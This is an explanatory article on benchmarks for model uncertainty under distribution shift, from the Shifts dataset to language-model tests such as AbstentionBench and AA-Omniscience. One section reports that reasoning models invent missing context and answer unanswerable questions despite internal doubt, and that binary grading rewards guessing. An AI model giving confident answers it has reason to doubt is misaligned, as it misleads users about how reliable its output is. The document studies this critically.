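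The Shifts dataset covers weather, translation and driving, and most of it comes from services run by Yandex, a Russian technology company. OATML, an Oxford research group that helped build it, pointed out in *Introducing the Shifts Challenge* (2021) that earlier tests mostly used artificial changes such as blur, which produce images unlike those a model is likely to encounter in use. Shifts has labels for the climate, city or type of unusual language, but unlike some other benchmarks, it lets researchers use them only for analysis, so a model can't look up whether an input is shifted.

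None of the 2021 baselines was a large pretrained model. Malinin and colleagues used boosted decision trees for weather. For translation and driving, they used networks trained only for each task. So their results show how ensembles and uncertainty scores behave on such data, but not what pretraining would add.

### Temperatures in a new climate

The weather data consist of 10 million records from about 8,000 weather stations, collected between September 2018 and September 2019. Each record has 123 features, mostly values such as temperature and wind at several heights that three existing forecasting systems produced. A model uses them to predict the air temperature two metres above the ground, or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation.

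The training set has 3.1 million records from tropical, dry and mild climates and ends in early April. About 561,000 test records come from the same climates and months. The shifted test set has about 577,000 records from snow and polar climates, from mid-May to early July. The shifted set is warmer on average than the training set, probably because it covers the northern summer and the training set mostly covers the northern winter.

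The main baseline is CatBoost, a gradient boosting program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The ensemble consists of ten CatBoost models with different random seeds, and each model predicts a mean and a variance for the temperature. Malinin and colleagues also trained FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. In the table below, RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, in degrees. R-AUC is the area under the error-retention curve, computed from squared errors, and lower is better.

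| Model | RMSE, familiar | RMSE, shifted | RMSE, all | R-AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single CatBoost | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.16 | 2.320 |
| CatBoost ensemble | 1.52 | 2.37 | 2.00 | 1.335 |
| Single FT-Transformer | 1.62 | 2.40 | 2.05 | 1.386 |
| FT-Transformer ensemble | 1.51 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 1.168 |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 | 2.25 | 1.91 | 1.151 |

The CatBoost ensemble lowers the error on shifted data by only 9%, but it lowers R-AUC by 42%. Better predictions explain little of the drop in R-AUC. If an expert corrected predictions in random order, the error would fall in a straight line to zero, and R-AUC would be half the average squared error. For the single CatBoost model, that is 2.16² / 2 = 2.33, almost exactly its actual R-AUC, so its predicted variances were nearly useless for finding large errors. For the ensemble, a random order would give 2.00, and its actual R-AUC is a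 third lower.

This gain is large mostly because the single CatBoost model is weak. A single FT-Transformer already has an R-AUC of 1.386, and an ensemble of them lowers it by 16%. Testing only boosted trees would therefore suggest that ensembles improve uncertainty far more than they did for the neural network.

### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

Cold regions might be hard to forecast for any model, so a higher error on shifted data doesn't prove that the shift caused it. Malinin and colleagues checked by giving a single CatBoost model more training data. Adding records from snow and polar climates, only for the original months, left the error on shifted data at 2.62 degrees. Adding later months, only for the original climates, lowered it to 2.28, and adding both lowered it to 2.15, so the season mattered more than the climate.

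Over half of the original one-degree gap between familiar and shifted data remained. The paper labels the last experiment "no shift", but its training data still lacked summer records from cold climates. The remaining gap could come from these missing records or from places where the weather is hard to predict anyway. For precipitation, the two additions helped about equally. Together they raised accuracy on shifted data from 44.5% to 51.5%, still far below the 66.7% on familiar data.

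Robustness tests on images have the same problem. A classifier may be less accurate on artistic renditions than on photographs partly because the renditions contain less information, so the difference in accuracy can overstate its lack of robustness.

### Finding errors and finding new climates

An ensemble offers several uncertainty scores, and the best one depends on its purpose. For temperature, the total variance of M models is

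total variance = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + variance of the means μ_m

where model m predicts mean μ_m and variance σ_m². The first term is the noise that the models themselves predict, and the second is their disagreement. A purer measure of disagreement is the expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL), the average divergence between the predictive distributions of two members. It is zero if all members predict the same distribution, however wide.

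The next table compares total uncertainty with disagreement for the CatBoost ensembles. F1-AUC measures how well each score finds errors, and AUROC measures how well it finds shifted records. A temperature prediction is acceptable if it is within one degree of the true value, because most people cannot feel a smaller difference. For precipitation, the table compares low confidence with reverse mutual information, another measure of disagreement.

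| Test | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, acceptable predictions (F1-AUC) | 52.4% | 50.4% |
| Temperature, shifted records (AUROC) | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Precipitation, correct predictions (F1-AUC) | 58.2% | 56.9% |
| Precipitation, shifted records (AUROC) | 66.2% | 83.7% |

Two imaginary weather stations show why one uncertainty score cannot be used to find both large errors and unfamiliar climates. The first station has a familiar climate with changeable weather, and all ten models predict the same mean with a variance of 9. The second has an unfamiliar polar climate, where each model predicts a variance of 1 and the variance between their means is also 1. The total variance is therefore 9 at the first station and 2 at the second. If these totals are accurate, they equal the expected squared errors. A forecaster looking for large errors should check the first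 station first, but one looking for unfamiliar climates should start with the second, where the models disagree.

How much the two aims conflict depends on the model. With the FT-Transformer ensemble, total variance and EPKL have almost the same F1-AUC, 53.8% and 53.6%, and their AUROCs for shifted records are 65.0% and 67.7%. This ensemble is better than CatBoost at finding errors but much worse at finding new climates. A weather service would therefore choose a different model and a different score for warning users about doubtful forecasts than for deciding where to collect more data.

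### Translating Reddit

For translation, Malinin and colleagues trained models on 62 million pairs of English and Russian sentences, mostly from news and parliamentary records. The familiar test set has 3,000 sentences from news articles, and the shifted one has 3,063 from Reddit, with slang, misspellings, emojis and missing punctuation. Editors corrected the Reddit sentences so that professional translators could write Russian references, but the models receive the original text.

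The baseline is an ensemble of three transformers. It produces five candidate translations per sentence, each with a confidence weight. GLEU scores a candidate from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with the reference. The main measure is the average of the five candidates' GLEU scores, weighted by confidence. A single model scores 30.4 on news and 23.2 on Reddit, and the ensemble scores 30.9 and 23.6.

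R-AUC falls only from 34.80 for the single model to 34.57 for the ensemble. With 100 minus GLEU as the error, a random order would give 36.62 and 36.40 respectively, so nearly all of the improvement comes from better translations rather than better ranking of the doubtful ones. Better ranking may also gain little under this measure. A sentence has many good translations, and even a very good one can score far below 100 if the reference uses other words, so most sentences have errors of similar size.

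Choosing better among the existing candidates would help more than the ensemble did. Always picking the one of the five candidates closest to the reference would raise a single model's score over both test sets from 26.8 to 32.7. This is an upper limit, because the choice requires knowing the reference, but it shows that the model often generates a better translation and ranks it too low. Testing only whether a classifier's top answer is right would not reveal this.

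### Where will the other car go?

The driving data contain 600,000 scenes that Yandex's self-driving cars recorded. A model receives five seconds of movement and a detailed map, and predicts where other vehicles will be at 25 points over the next five seconds. It trains on 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain or snow. The familiar test set has 26,865 more scenes of this kind, and the shifted one has 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain, sleet or snow.

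At a T-junction, a car may turn left or right, so the model predicts up to five paths and gives each a weight. The obvious measure of error, the weighted average distance between the predicted and actual paths, can give a wrong prediction the same score as a correct one. Suppose the car is equally likely to end up ten metres to the left or right. A model that gives both turns equal weight is off by 0 metres on one path and 20 on the other, an average of 10. A model that predicts driving straight into the opposite wall is also off by 10 metres. If the turns vary a little from car to car, the straight path scores slightly better.

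Malinin and colleagues therefore added a corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL). If c_d is the weight of path d, s_td its position at time t, and y_t the car's true position, the measure for one vehicle is

cNLL = −ln Σ_d c_d · exp(−½ Σ_t ‖y_t − s_td‖²)

The sum inside the logarithm is large if any path with a reasonable weight is close to the truth. In a simplified version of the T-junction with one position instead of 25, predicting both turns gives a cNLL of about 1, while predicting the middle gives about 50.

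The driving tests used two kinds of network. The behavioural cloning network (BC) predicts a path one step at a time. The deep imitative model (DIM) also works step by step, but by transforming random noise. Each member of an ensemble generates ten paths, every member scores all of them, and the ensemble keeps the five with the highest average score. Low average scores for these five paths mean high uncertainty. The table shows results on the familiar and shifted test scenes together.

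| Model | cNLL | Weighted distance | R-AUC, cNLL | R-AUC, distance | Detecting shifted scenes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one network | 67.9 | 1.16 m | 12.91 | 0.293 | 52.8% |
| BC, five networks | 65.2 | 1.08 m | 10.57 | 0.258 | 52.1% |
| DIM, one network | 55.6 | 1.62 m | 14.32 | 0.458 | 51.8% |
| DIM, five networks | 56.7 | 1.49 m | 15.16 | 0.411 | 50.9% |

A larger ensemble improves BC on both distance and cNLL. For DIM, it improves the R-AUC for distance but worsens the R-AUC for cNLL. This may be because choosing five paths from fifty favours the most likely manoeuvre and drops rarer ones, which shortens the average distance but raises the cNLL when the vehicle makes an unexpected turn. Larger ensembles did not always help BC, though. When its networks used dropout at prediction time, the R-AUC fell from 10.22 with one network to 9.99 with three, then rose to 10.41 with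 five.

The models differ in the same way before any scene is withheld. BC has the smaller weighted distance, while DIM has the better cNLL. This is probably because DIM is better at predicting several distinct options but adds needless variety in simple scenes. A developer who measured only distance would choose BC and might not notice that it handles junctions worse.

Both kinds of network are close to chance at detecting shifted scenes, but their uncertainty helps find errors. The next table compares each ensemble's R-AUC with the area that a random order would give, which is half the average error. Each row uses the same uncertainty score for R-AUC and shift detection.

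| Ensemble | Area, random order | Actual R-AUC | Reduction | Detecting shifted data (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, CatBoost | 2.00 | 1.335 | 33% | 66.0% |
| Precipitation, CatBoost | 0.214 | 0.164 | 23% | 66.2% |
| Translation | 36.4 | 34.57 | 5% | 80.1% |
| Driving, BC (cNLL) | 32.6 | 10.57 | 68% | 52.1% |
| Driving, DIM (cNLL) | 28.4 | 15.16 | 47% | 50.9% |

The translation ensemble is the best at recognising shifted data but gains the least from its ranking of errors, while the reverse is true of the driving ensembles. The reductions are not directly comparable between tasks, because cNLL grows with the square of the distance, so a few very bad predictions can make up much of the total, and finding them reduces it greatly. The driving results alone are still enough to support the premise of Shifts, since the BC ensemble's uncertainty would have seemed worthless in a test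 of shift detection only, yet it removes two-thirds of the area.

Malinin and colleagues suggest that shift detection failed because the future is very uncertain in all the scenes. Their choice of scenes may have contributed, since they deliberately included more of those on which Yandex's own prediction system made mistakes. Unusually difficult Moscow scenes are harder to distinguish from foreign ones by uncertainty.

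### A better detector for unfamiliar roads

Later work has made shifted driving scenes much easier to detect. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, leave the prediction model unchanged and train a second output network, or decoder, on a task whose answer is already known. They split the five seconds of observed movement in half, and the new decoder predicts the second half from the first. For each test scene, they compute the loss L of this prediction and its gradient with respect to h, the input to the decoder's last layer. The score is the length of that gradient:

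S = ‖∇_h L‖

The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the network's internal representation, and it can rank scenes differently from the loss. For a single bell-shaped prediction with standard deviation σ, the gradient with respect to the mean is the error divided by σ². If the network is off by 0.1 metres with σ = 0.1, the loss is low but the gradient has size 10. If it is off by one metre with σ = 1, the loss is higher but the gradient has size 1.

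On the Shifts driving data, the gradient-based score has an AUROC of 71.0%. The best earlier method, which fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the network's internal representations, had 56.8%, and the 2021 baselines had 50.9–52.8%. Using the loss instead of its gradient lowers the AUROC to 51.0%. The choice of layer also matters, since taking the gradient with respect to all the decoder's weights gives only 58.7%.

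The method is less dependable on Argoverse, another driving dataset. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and tried to detect them at test time. The AUROCs were between 70.3% and 79.2%, but the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts. They suspect that training failed to converge because they had removed so much data. Before using the score as a warning, a developer would need labelled examples to learn whether a high or a low score means "unfamiliar".

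The Shifts result covers only half of what the dataset was built to test, because the evaluation did not measure whether scenes with high scores also have large prediction errors. An experiment in a driving simulator comes closer to testing whether the score predicts failures. One second before a crash, the score distinguished collisions from safe driving with an AUROC of 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% at roundabouts, compared with 67.9% and 91.1% for the best alternative. It takes three to four milliseconds to compute, which is fast enough for use in a moving car. But half of the simulated test episodes were crashes, whereas a system in a real car would have to detect crashes among a vast number of safe journeys.

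### The engine power of a ship

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin et al., 2022) added a task with a different kind of shift. A model predicts the power a cargo ship's engine delivers to its shaft, using speed, draught, weather and the time since the ship's last dry-dock cleaning. Shipping companies use such predictions to choose routes and decide how much fuel to carry. Sensors on one merchant ship recorded the data every minute for four years, and the training set has 530,706 records.

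The test sets differ from the training set in wind speed and in time. Over time, the sensors drift, and marine growth on the hull means the ship needs more power for the same speed. The relation between the measured conditions and the correct answer therefore partly changes, so this is more than a covariate shift.

A second version of the data replaces the measured power with the output of a physics model, which makes it possible to test conditions that rarely occur. Captains rarely sail fast in a storm, so a network may learn that storms go with low speeds without learning how each affects power. A real test set contains the same correlation and would not reveal the mistake. Malinin and colleagues therefore built a "generalisation set" of 2.5 million artificial records by drawing each condition independently from its full range.

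They compared ordinary neural networks, Bayesian networks trained by variational inference, and a symbolic model from DeepSea, the company that supplied the data. Each ensemble has ten members. RMSE is in kilowatts and R-AUC in units of 100,000 square kilowatts.

| Model | RMSE, real familiar | RMSE, real shifted | RMSE, generalisation set | R-AUC, real | R-AUC, generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
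| Single neural network | 1,296 | 1,985 | 1,487 | 10.97 | 5.27 |
| Single variational network | 1,255 | 1,916 | 1,458 | 9.57 | 4.53 |
| Single symbolic model | 1,403 | 2,366 | 1,213 | 17.51 | 4.55 |
| Neural network ensemble | 1,264 | 1,928 | 1,427 | 9.52 | 4.20 |
| Variational ensemble | 1,243 | 1,895 | 1,446 | 9.13 | 4.32 |
| Symbolic ensemble | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,204 | 13.56 | 4.41 |

The symbolic model performs worst on real data, even under shift, but has the smallest errors on the generalisation set. It relies on fewer of the correlations in real voyages, which helps when those correlations disappear. The comparison may overstate how well it generalises, though, if its equations resemble those of the physics model that generated the correct answers.

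The ranking changes again when uncertainty is taken into account. On the generalisation set, the neural network ensemble has larger errors than the symbolic one but a lower R-AUC. Ordering the cases at random would give areas of about 10.2 for the neural ensemble and 7.2 for the symbolic one, and ordering them by uncertainty reduces these by 59% and 39%. The neural ensemble is therefore slightly better if an expert can take over in doubtful cases. A route planner has no such expert, and Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how route-planning software should use the uncertainty, or whether to judge the result by the fuel a real ship burns.

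### Could anyone beat the baselines?

The organisers of Shifts ran a public competition at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge* reports that 50 participants from 13 countries entered the first phase and that 17 teams and individuals went on to the final phase. The weather and driving tracks had winners, but the translation track had none because no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

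The participants' failure to beat the translation baseline is weak evidence that the task is especially hard. Training that baseline took about two days on eight GPUs, whereas each CatBoost model for weather trained in under eight hours on a laptop, so participants could try many more ideas on weather. The failure is, however, consistent with the small gain the organisers got from their own translation ensemble.

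*More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes the winning weather entry, an ensemble of neural networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the temperature. Three variants took the top three places on the leaderboard, although the prizes went to three different teams. Bondarenko attributes the success to basic properties of deep learning. The organisers' results are consistent with this. Their FT-Transformer ensemble had a lower (better) R-AUC than their CatBoost ensemble, though combining the two did slightly better than either.

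The competition was also a little easier than the premise of Shifts implies. According to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, participants received the final test inputs, without the answers or the labels for climate and city, and had two weeks to tune their models before submitting. They could therefore study the unfamiliar inputs in advance, whereas a model in a car or a weather service has to cope with a new situation as it arises.

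### Pretrained models for tables

Researchers have since built large pretrained models for tables, the format of the weather and shipping data. The best documented is TabPFN, which takes a whole table of labelled examples as input and predicts the missing labels in new rows. Its developers train it on artificial tables rather than web data. As *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, they generate these tables from a chosen mixture of random processes and train the network to predict held-out entries. This teaches it to approximate Bayesian predictions under the assumption that real tables come from the same mixture. Its uncertainty therefore depends closely on that mixture, and later versions add missing values, outliers and irrelevant columns to make the mixture more realistic.

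Results under shift are mixed. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN v2 with XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, on nine tabular datasets with shifts. XGBoost was more accurate under both covariate shift and concept shift (a change in the relation between inputs and labels), but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. *TabPFN* (2025), which explains the model to statisticians, found that it can sometimes beat specialised methods for covariate shift without any adaptation. If this pattern holds more widely, TabPFN should cope better with a new climate, which is a covariate shift, than with the gradual fouling of a ship's hull, which is a concept shift.

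Neither comparison uses the Shifts data, and the first scored only the quality of the predictions, not whether uncertainty rises with the size of the error. The Shifts weather task is also much larger, with 3.1 million training records. TabPFN's developers claimed superior results for tables of up to 10,000 rows, and the test against XGBoost cut its datasets to at most 50,000 rows because of memory limits. A fair comparison on the weather task would have to show whether the artificial pretraining makes up for the real records that the model cannot take in.

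## How are these tests applied to language models that write free text?

A classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of answers. T5-Plex did the same on NaLUE, where every area, domain and intent came from a list. A chatbot instead writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its L tokens:

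P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) · P(y_2 | y_1, x) · … · P(y_L | y_1 … y_{L−1}, x)

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If a model gives every token a probability of 95%, an answer of two tokens has a probability of 90% and an answer of 40 tokens has a probability of 13%, even if both are right.

A model also splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, point out that uncertainty about wording is usually irrelevant as long as the meaning stays the same. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France ten times, with four answers of "Paris", three of "It's Paris" and three of "The capital is Paris". If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy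 is 1.09, the same as for four answers of "Paris", three of "Lyon" and three of "Nice". Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first, which gives 0 when every answer means Paris and 1.09 when the answers name three different cities.

These tests need a way to decide whether a written answer is right. Older measures count the words the answer shares with a reference answer, so one that differs from the reference only by the word "not" scores highly. Many newer suites use a second language model to judge the answer, and its mistakes affect the results.

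Companies often release only a model's text output, not its token probabilities. Researchers can then sample several answers and compare them, or ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers.

After pretraining, a chatbot is trained to follow instructions and then, through reinforcement learning, to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This can change its confidence without changing its knowledge. *BAS* (2026), which proposes a new score for confidence, cites evidence from 2023 that such training can worsen the calibration of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

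### What each classical test becomes

HELM, a broad evaluation of language models from 2022, already reported calibration beside accuracy. Later suites cover more of the classical tests, though none covers them all:

| Test for classifiers | Counterpart for language models | What current suites leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Stated or token-based confidence, compared with the share of right answers | Long answers that are partly right |
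| Selective prediction | Discarding the least certain answers, or letting the model decline | Often the cost of a wrong answer |
| Open-set recognition | Questions with missing information, false premises or invented names | A clear line between familiar and unfamiliar |
| Label uncertainty | Questions whose answer depends on personal views | Whether the model's answers match the spread of human answers |
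| Few-shot uncertainty | Confidence after a few examples in the prompt | How confidence changes with the number of examples |
| Active learning | Choosing which questions people should answer next | The whole task |

Of these tests, open-set recognition has the loosest counterpart for language models, because nobody has a list of what a chatbot trained on much of the web should know. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) avoids this problem by including questions about things that do not exist, which no training data could answer. Its other tasks check whether an answer agrees with a supplied text, whether a short answer is right, and whether Wikipedia supports each claim in a long one.

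Tests of few-shot uncertainty have no real counterpart yet for language models that write free text. Vashurin and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt for three of their question sets. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses five, three or one, depending on the task. Neither benchmark varies the number of examples within a task, so neither measures whether a model is suitably less confident after seeing one example than after seeing five.

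### Is it worth sampling several answers?

Vashurin and colleagues compared nearly thirty ways of measuring uncertainty on conversation questions, trivia, exam questions, school mathematics, translation and summarization. Their main score is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). They draw an accuracy-rejection curve with average quality in place of accuracy, and compare the area A under it with the areas for a random order and for the best possible order:

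PRR = (A_method − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

The score is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect order. It turns the two reference curves that Malinin and colleagues drew for Shifts into a single number. It depends less on the overall quality of the answers than R-AUC does, because it divides by the largest possible improvement over a random order.

The table gives the PRR by answer length in characters, pooled over all the tasks and two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B.

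| Method | Full answers needed | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | One | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Degree matrix | Several | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | One | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.14 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | One, plus a check | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

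The plain probability works best for the shortest answers, so sampling wastes compute there, but the degree matrix does more than twice as well for long ones. This method samples several answers, uses another model to judge whether each one implies the others, and treats low agreement as uncertainty. It doesn't use token probabilities, so it also works on models whose probabilities aren't available. But each extra sample requires generating another full answer, and ten answers make 45 pairs to compare.

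Relative Mahalanobis distance helped to detect new classes of images but is useless here, so an input's unfamiliarity is again a poor predictor of whether the answer is right.

Two features of the benchmark may make the sampling methods look better than they are. Answers of one or two characters are mostly letters in multiple-choice questions, so the table cannot separate the effect of length from that of the task. The researchers also measured quality with AlignScore, a model that checks whether one text supports another, and the degree matrix relies on a similar judgement. On translation, methods of this kind won clearly under AlignScore, but no method clearly won under COMET, another measure of translation quality.

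Sampling several whole texts does not help find a single false claim, because another sample may not mention the same fact. Vashurin and colleagues had models write biographies of 100 people, split the biographies into claims and checked each claim with GPT-4. The best method replaces individual words with the model's own alternatives and tests whether the meaning of the claim changes. It ranked false claims above true ones with an AUROC of 0.74 for Mistral in English, compared with 0.65 for the plain probability. For the Chinese biographies, which another model wrote, it reached only 0.61.

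These models were small even in 2024, which may be why asking them to check their own answers worked so badly. Sampling has kept some of its advantage on models that reason before they answer. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), counting the distinct meanings among several answers from a small Llama model gave an AUROC of 0.81 on one benchmark, against 0.67 for the probability of the answer. Their ECEs were similar, at 0.25 and 0.27 respectively. SelfCheckGPT, which also compares samples, had an AUROC of 0.75 but an ECE of 0.43. Sampling can therefore improve the ranking of answers while leaving the confidence values as poorly calibrated as before, or making them worse.

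Poor calibration can be corrected in these models, as it can in classifiers. Vashurin and colleagues fitted a rising curve from uncertainty to average quality on held-out answers, which made the scores much better calibrated without changing their order.

Neither comparison shows whether an ensemble of separately trained language models would do better. Vashurin and colleagues call ensembles a very strong baseline for classification but left them out of their benchmark. Sampling repeatedly from a single network is a substitute that needs less compute, but a mistake the network makes every time will look like certainty.

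### Counting the answers a model cannot rule out

Ye and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by turning every task into multiple choice, even dialogue and summarization. Each of their five tasks has 10,000 questions with six options, two of which are "I don't know" and "None of the above". They use conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target and measure uncertainty by the size of the resulting set of options.

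In the simpler of the two versions, the score of an option is one minus its probability. The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the right options' scores on half of the questions. If the threshold is 0.85, every option with a probability of at least 15% enters the set. A model that gives the options 50%, 30%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% therefore has a set of two.

The main finding of a 2024 study is that more accurate models may be less certain. On summarization, InternLM-7B was more accurate than Falcon-7B (34.4% versus 24.7%) but less certain, with an average set of 4.47 options versus 3.92. Averaged over the five tasks, however, the eleven models rank almost the same by accuracy as by certainty, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The six most accurate models are also the six most certain, in the same order.

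Some of the reversals on single tasks come from how the sets are built. On everyday inference, Qwen-14B was 91.0% accurate, so returning only its first choice would have met the 90% target. Yet its sets averaged 2.02 options, more than the 1.88 of Yi-6B, which was 76.5% accurate. Ye and colleagues average two versions of the method, one of which tends to give larger sets, and Qwen-14B's sets contained the right answer 95.3% of the time. A good deal of its apparent uncertainty therefore comes from the method making sets larger than the target required.

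The effect of later training is harder to attribute to other causes. At three sizes of Llama 2, the versions trained to follow instructions had larger prediction sets than the original pretrained versions. With the original prompt format, the two smaller models became more accurate but less certain after this training.

For models whose probabilities are not available, Ye and colleagues estimated them by asking each exam question 50 times and counting the answers. GPT-4 was 81.8% accurate with an average set size of 1.65, and GPT-3.5 was 63.0% accurate with an average of 3.05. The researchers checked the method on Qwen-72B, whose probabilities are public and take only a single pass to obtain. Sampling gave an average set size of 2.43, close to the 2.33 from the probabilities, but lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 70.3%.

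The method's guarantee no longer holds when the model writes free text. Ye and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and built sets from the samples. Coverage for the seven models ranged from 76.5% to 88.9%, below the 90% target. This is because a set can't contain the right answer if none of the 20 samples is right.

### Questions that should get no answer

All these tests use questions that have a right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can detect when a question has no right answer or leaves out information needed to answer it. It combines 20 datasets, which contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: answers that nobody knows, false premises, events after the training data, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent.

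Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the questions by taking problems in mathematics and science and deleting everything before the final question. "Anna has 12 apples and gives 5 away. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A good response says that information is missing. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declines to give a definite answer. Recall alone would reward a model that always declines, but the researchers found that the models rarely declined without reason. A small Llama model judges the responses, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

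Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Average recall across all datasets hardly changed between Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy did not consistently predict recall either, since more accurate models declined to answer more often on mathematics problems with missing context but less often on questions about events after their training data.

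Training models to reason made this worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. Recall fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing context. Raising the reasoning limit of one from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall stayed flat or fell.

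The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't. This would make the failure easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. A prompt describing when to decline raised recall in AbstentionBench, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting solves the underlying problem.

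The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The opinion questions also cover only half of label uncertainty. They test whether a model avoids taking sides, which it could do without knowing how opinion is divided. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) instead evaluates models against exactly known uncertainty. This avoids relying on small panels of raters but does not measure human disagreement.

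### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kirichenko and colleagues tested an open model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. Recall tended to rise in the first two stages and fell in the last, which used reinforcement learning to reward verifiably correct answers. They suspect that these clear-cut rewards discourage a model from expressing doubt.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so declining is never the best strategy. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 70 but also adds an average of 30 wrong answers. Developers who choose models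 by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks graded this way, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty λ for each wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

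With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of nine points, the threshold is 90%. Under the one-point penalty, the guesser in the example scores 70 − 30 = 40 and the model that declines scores 60.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 short factual questions covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The models have no search tools and are told in the prompt that declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong, got partly right or did not answer.

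When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, at 39%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of questions correctly but had the highest net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

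Scores have risen quickly since. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In an edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* from the time of GPT-5.5, that model was the most accurate at 57%, but its net score of 20 was behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 33. A later edition put GPT-6 Astra first with 44.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On its three measures, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score at 54, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%.

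Fable 5.1's net score is 46, so it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions, which is more than two-thirds of those it does not get right. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it is right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on only 5%. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it can be right on at most about 48%. A model with modest knowledge can therefore have a low hallucination rate. In the earlier edition that Astra led, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of all, 1%.

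### What should a wrong answer cost?

The ranking depends on the size of the penalty, and one point is only one possible choice. If Fable and Carbon kept answering the same questions, Fable would score higher with any penalty below about half a point, and Carbon would score higher with any penalty above that. A novelist looking for ideas might reasonably prefer Fable, while a pharmacist might prefer Carbon.

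*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the score at many penalties for wrong answers, each expressed as the confidence p* above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model outscores a program that never answers if and only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above p*. Leaving partly right answers aside, Fable is right on about 76% of its attempts and Carbon on about 93%, so at p* = 0.9 Carbon scores above that program and Fable scores below it. The paper also recommends reporting abstention rates alongside accuracy. It criticizes HELM and AbstentionBench because, although they measure calibration or abstention, they do not score declining to answer as a separate action when ranking models.

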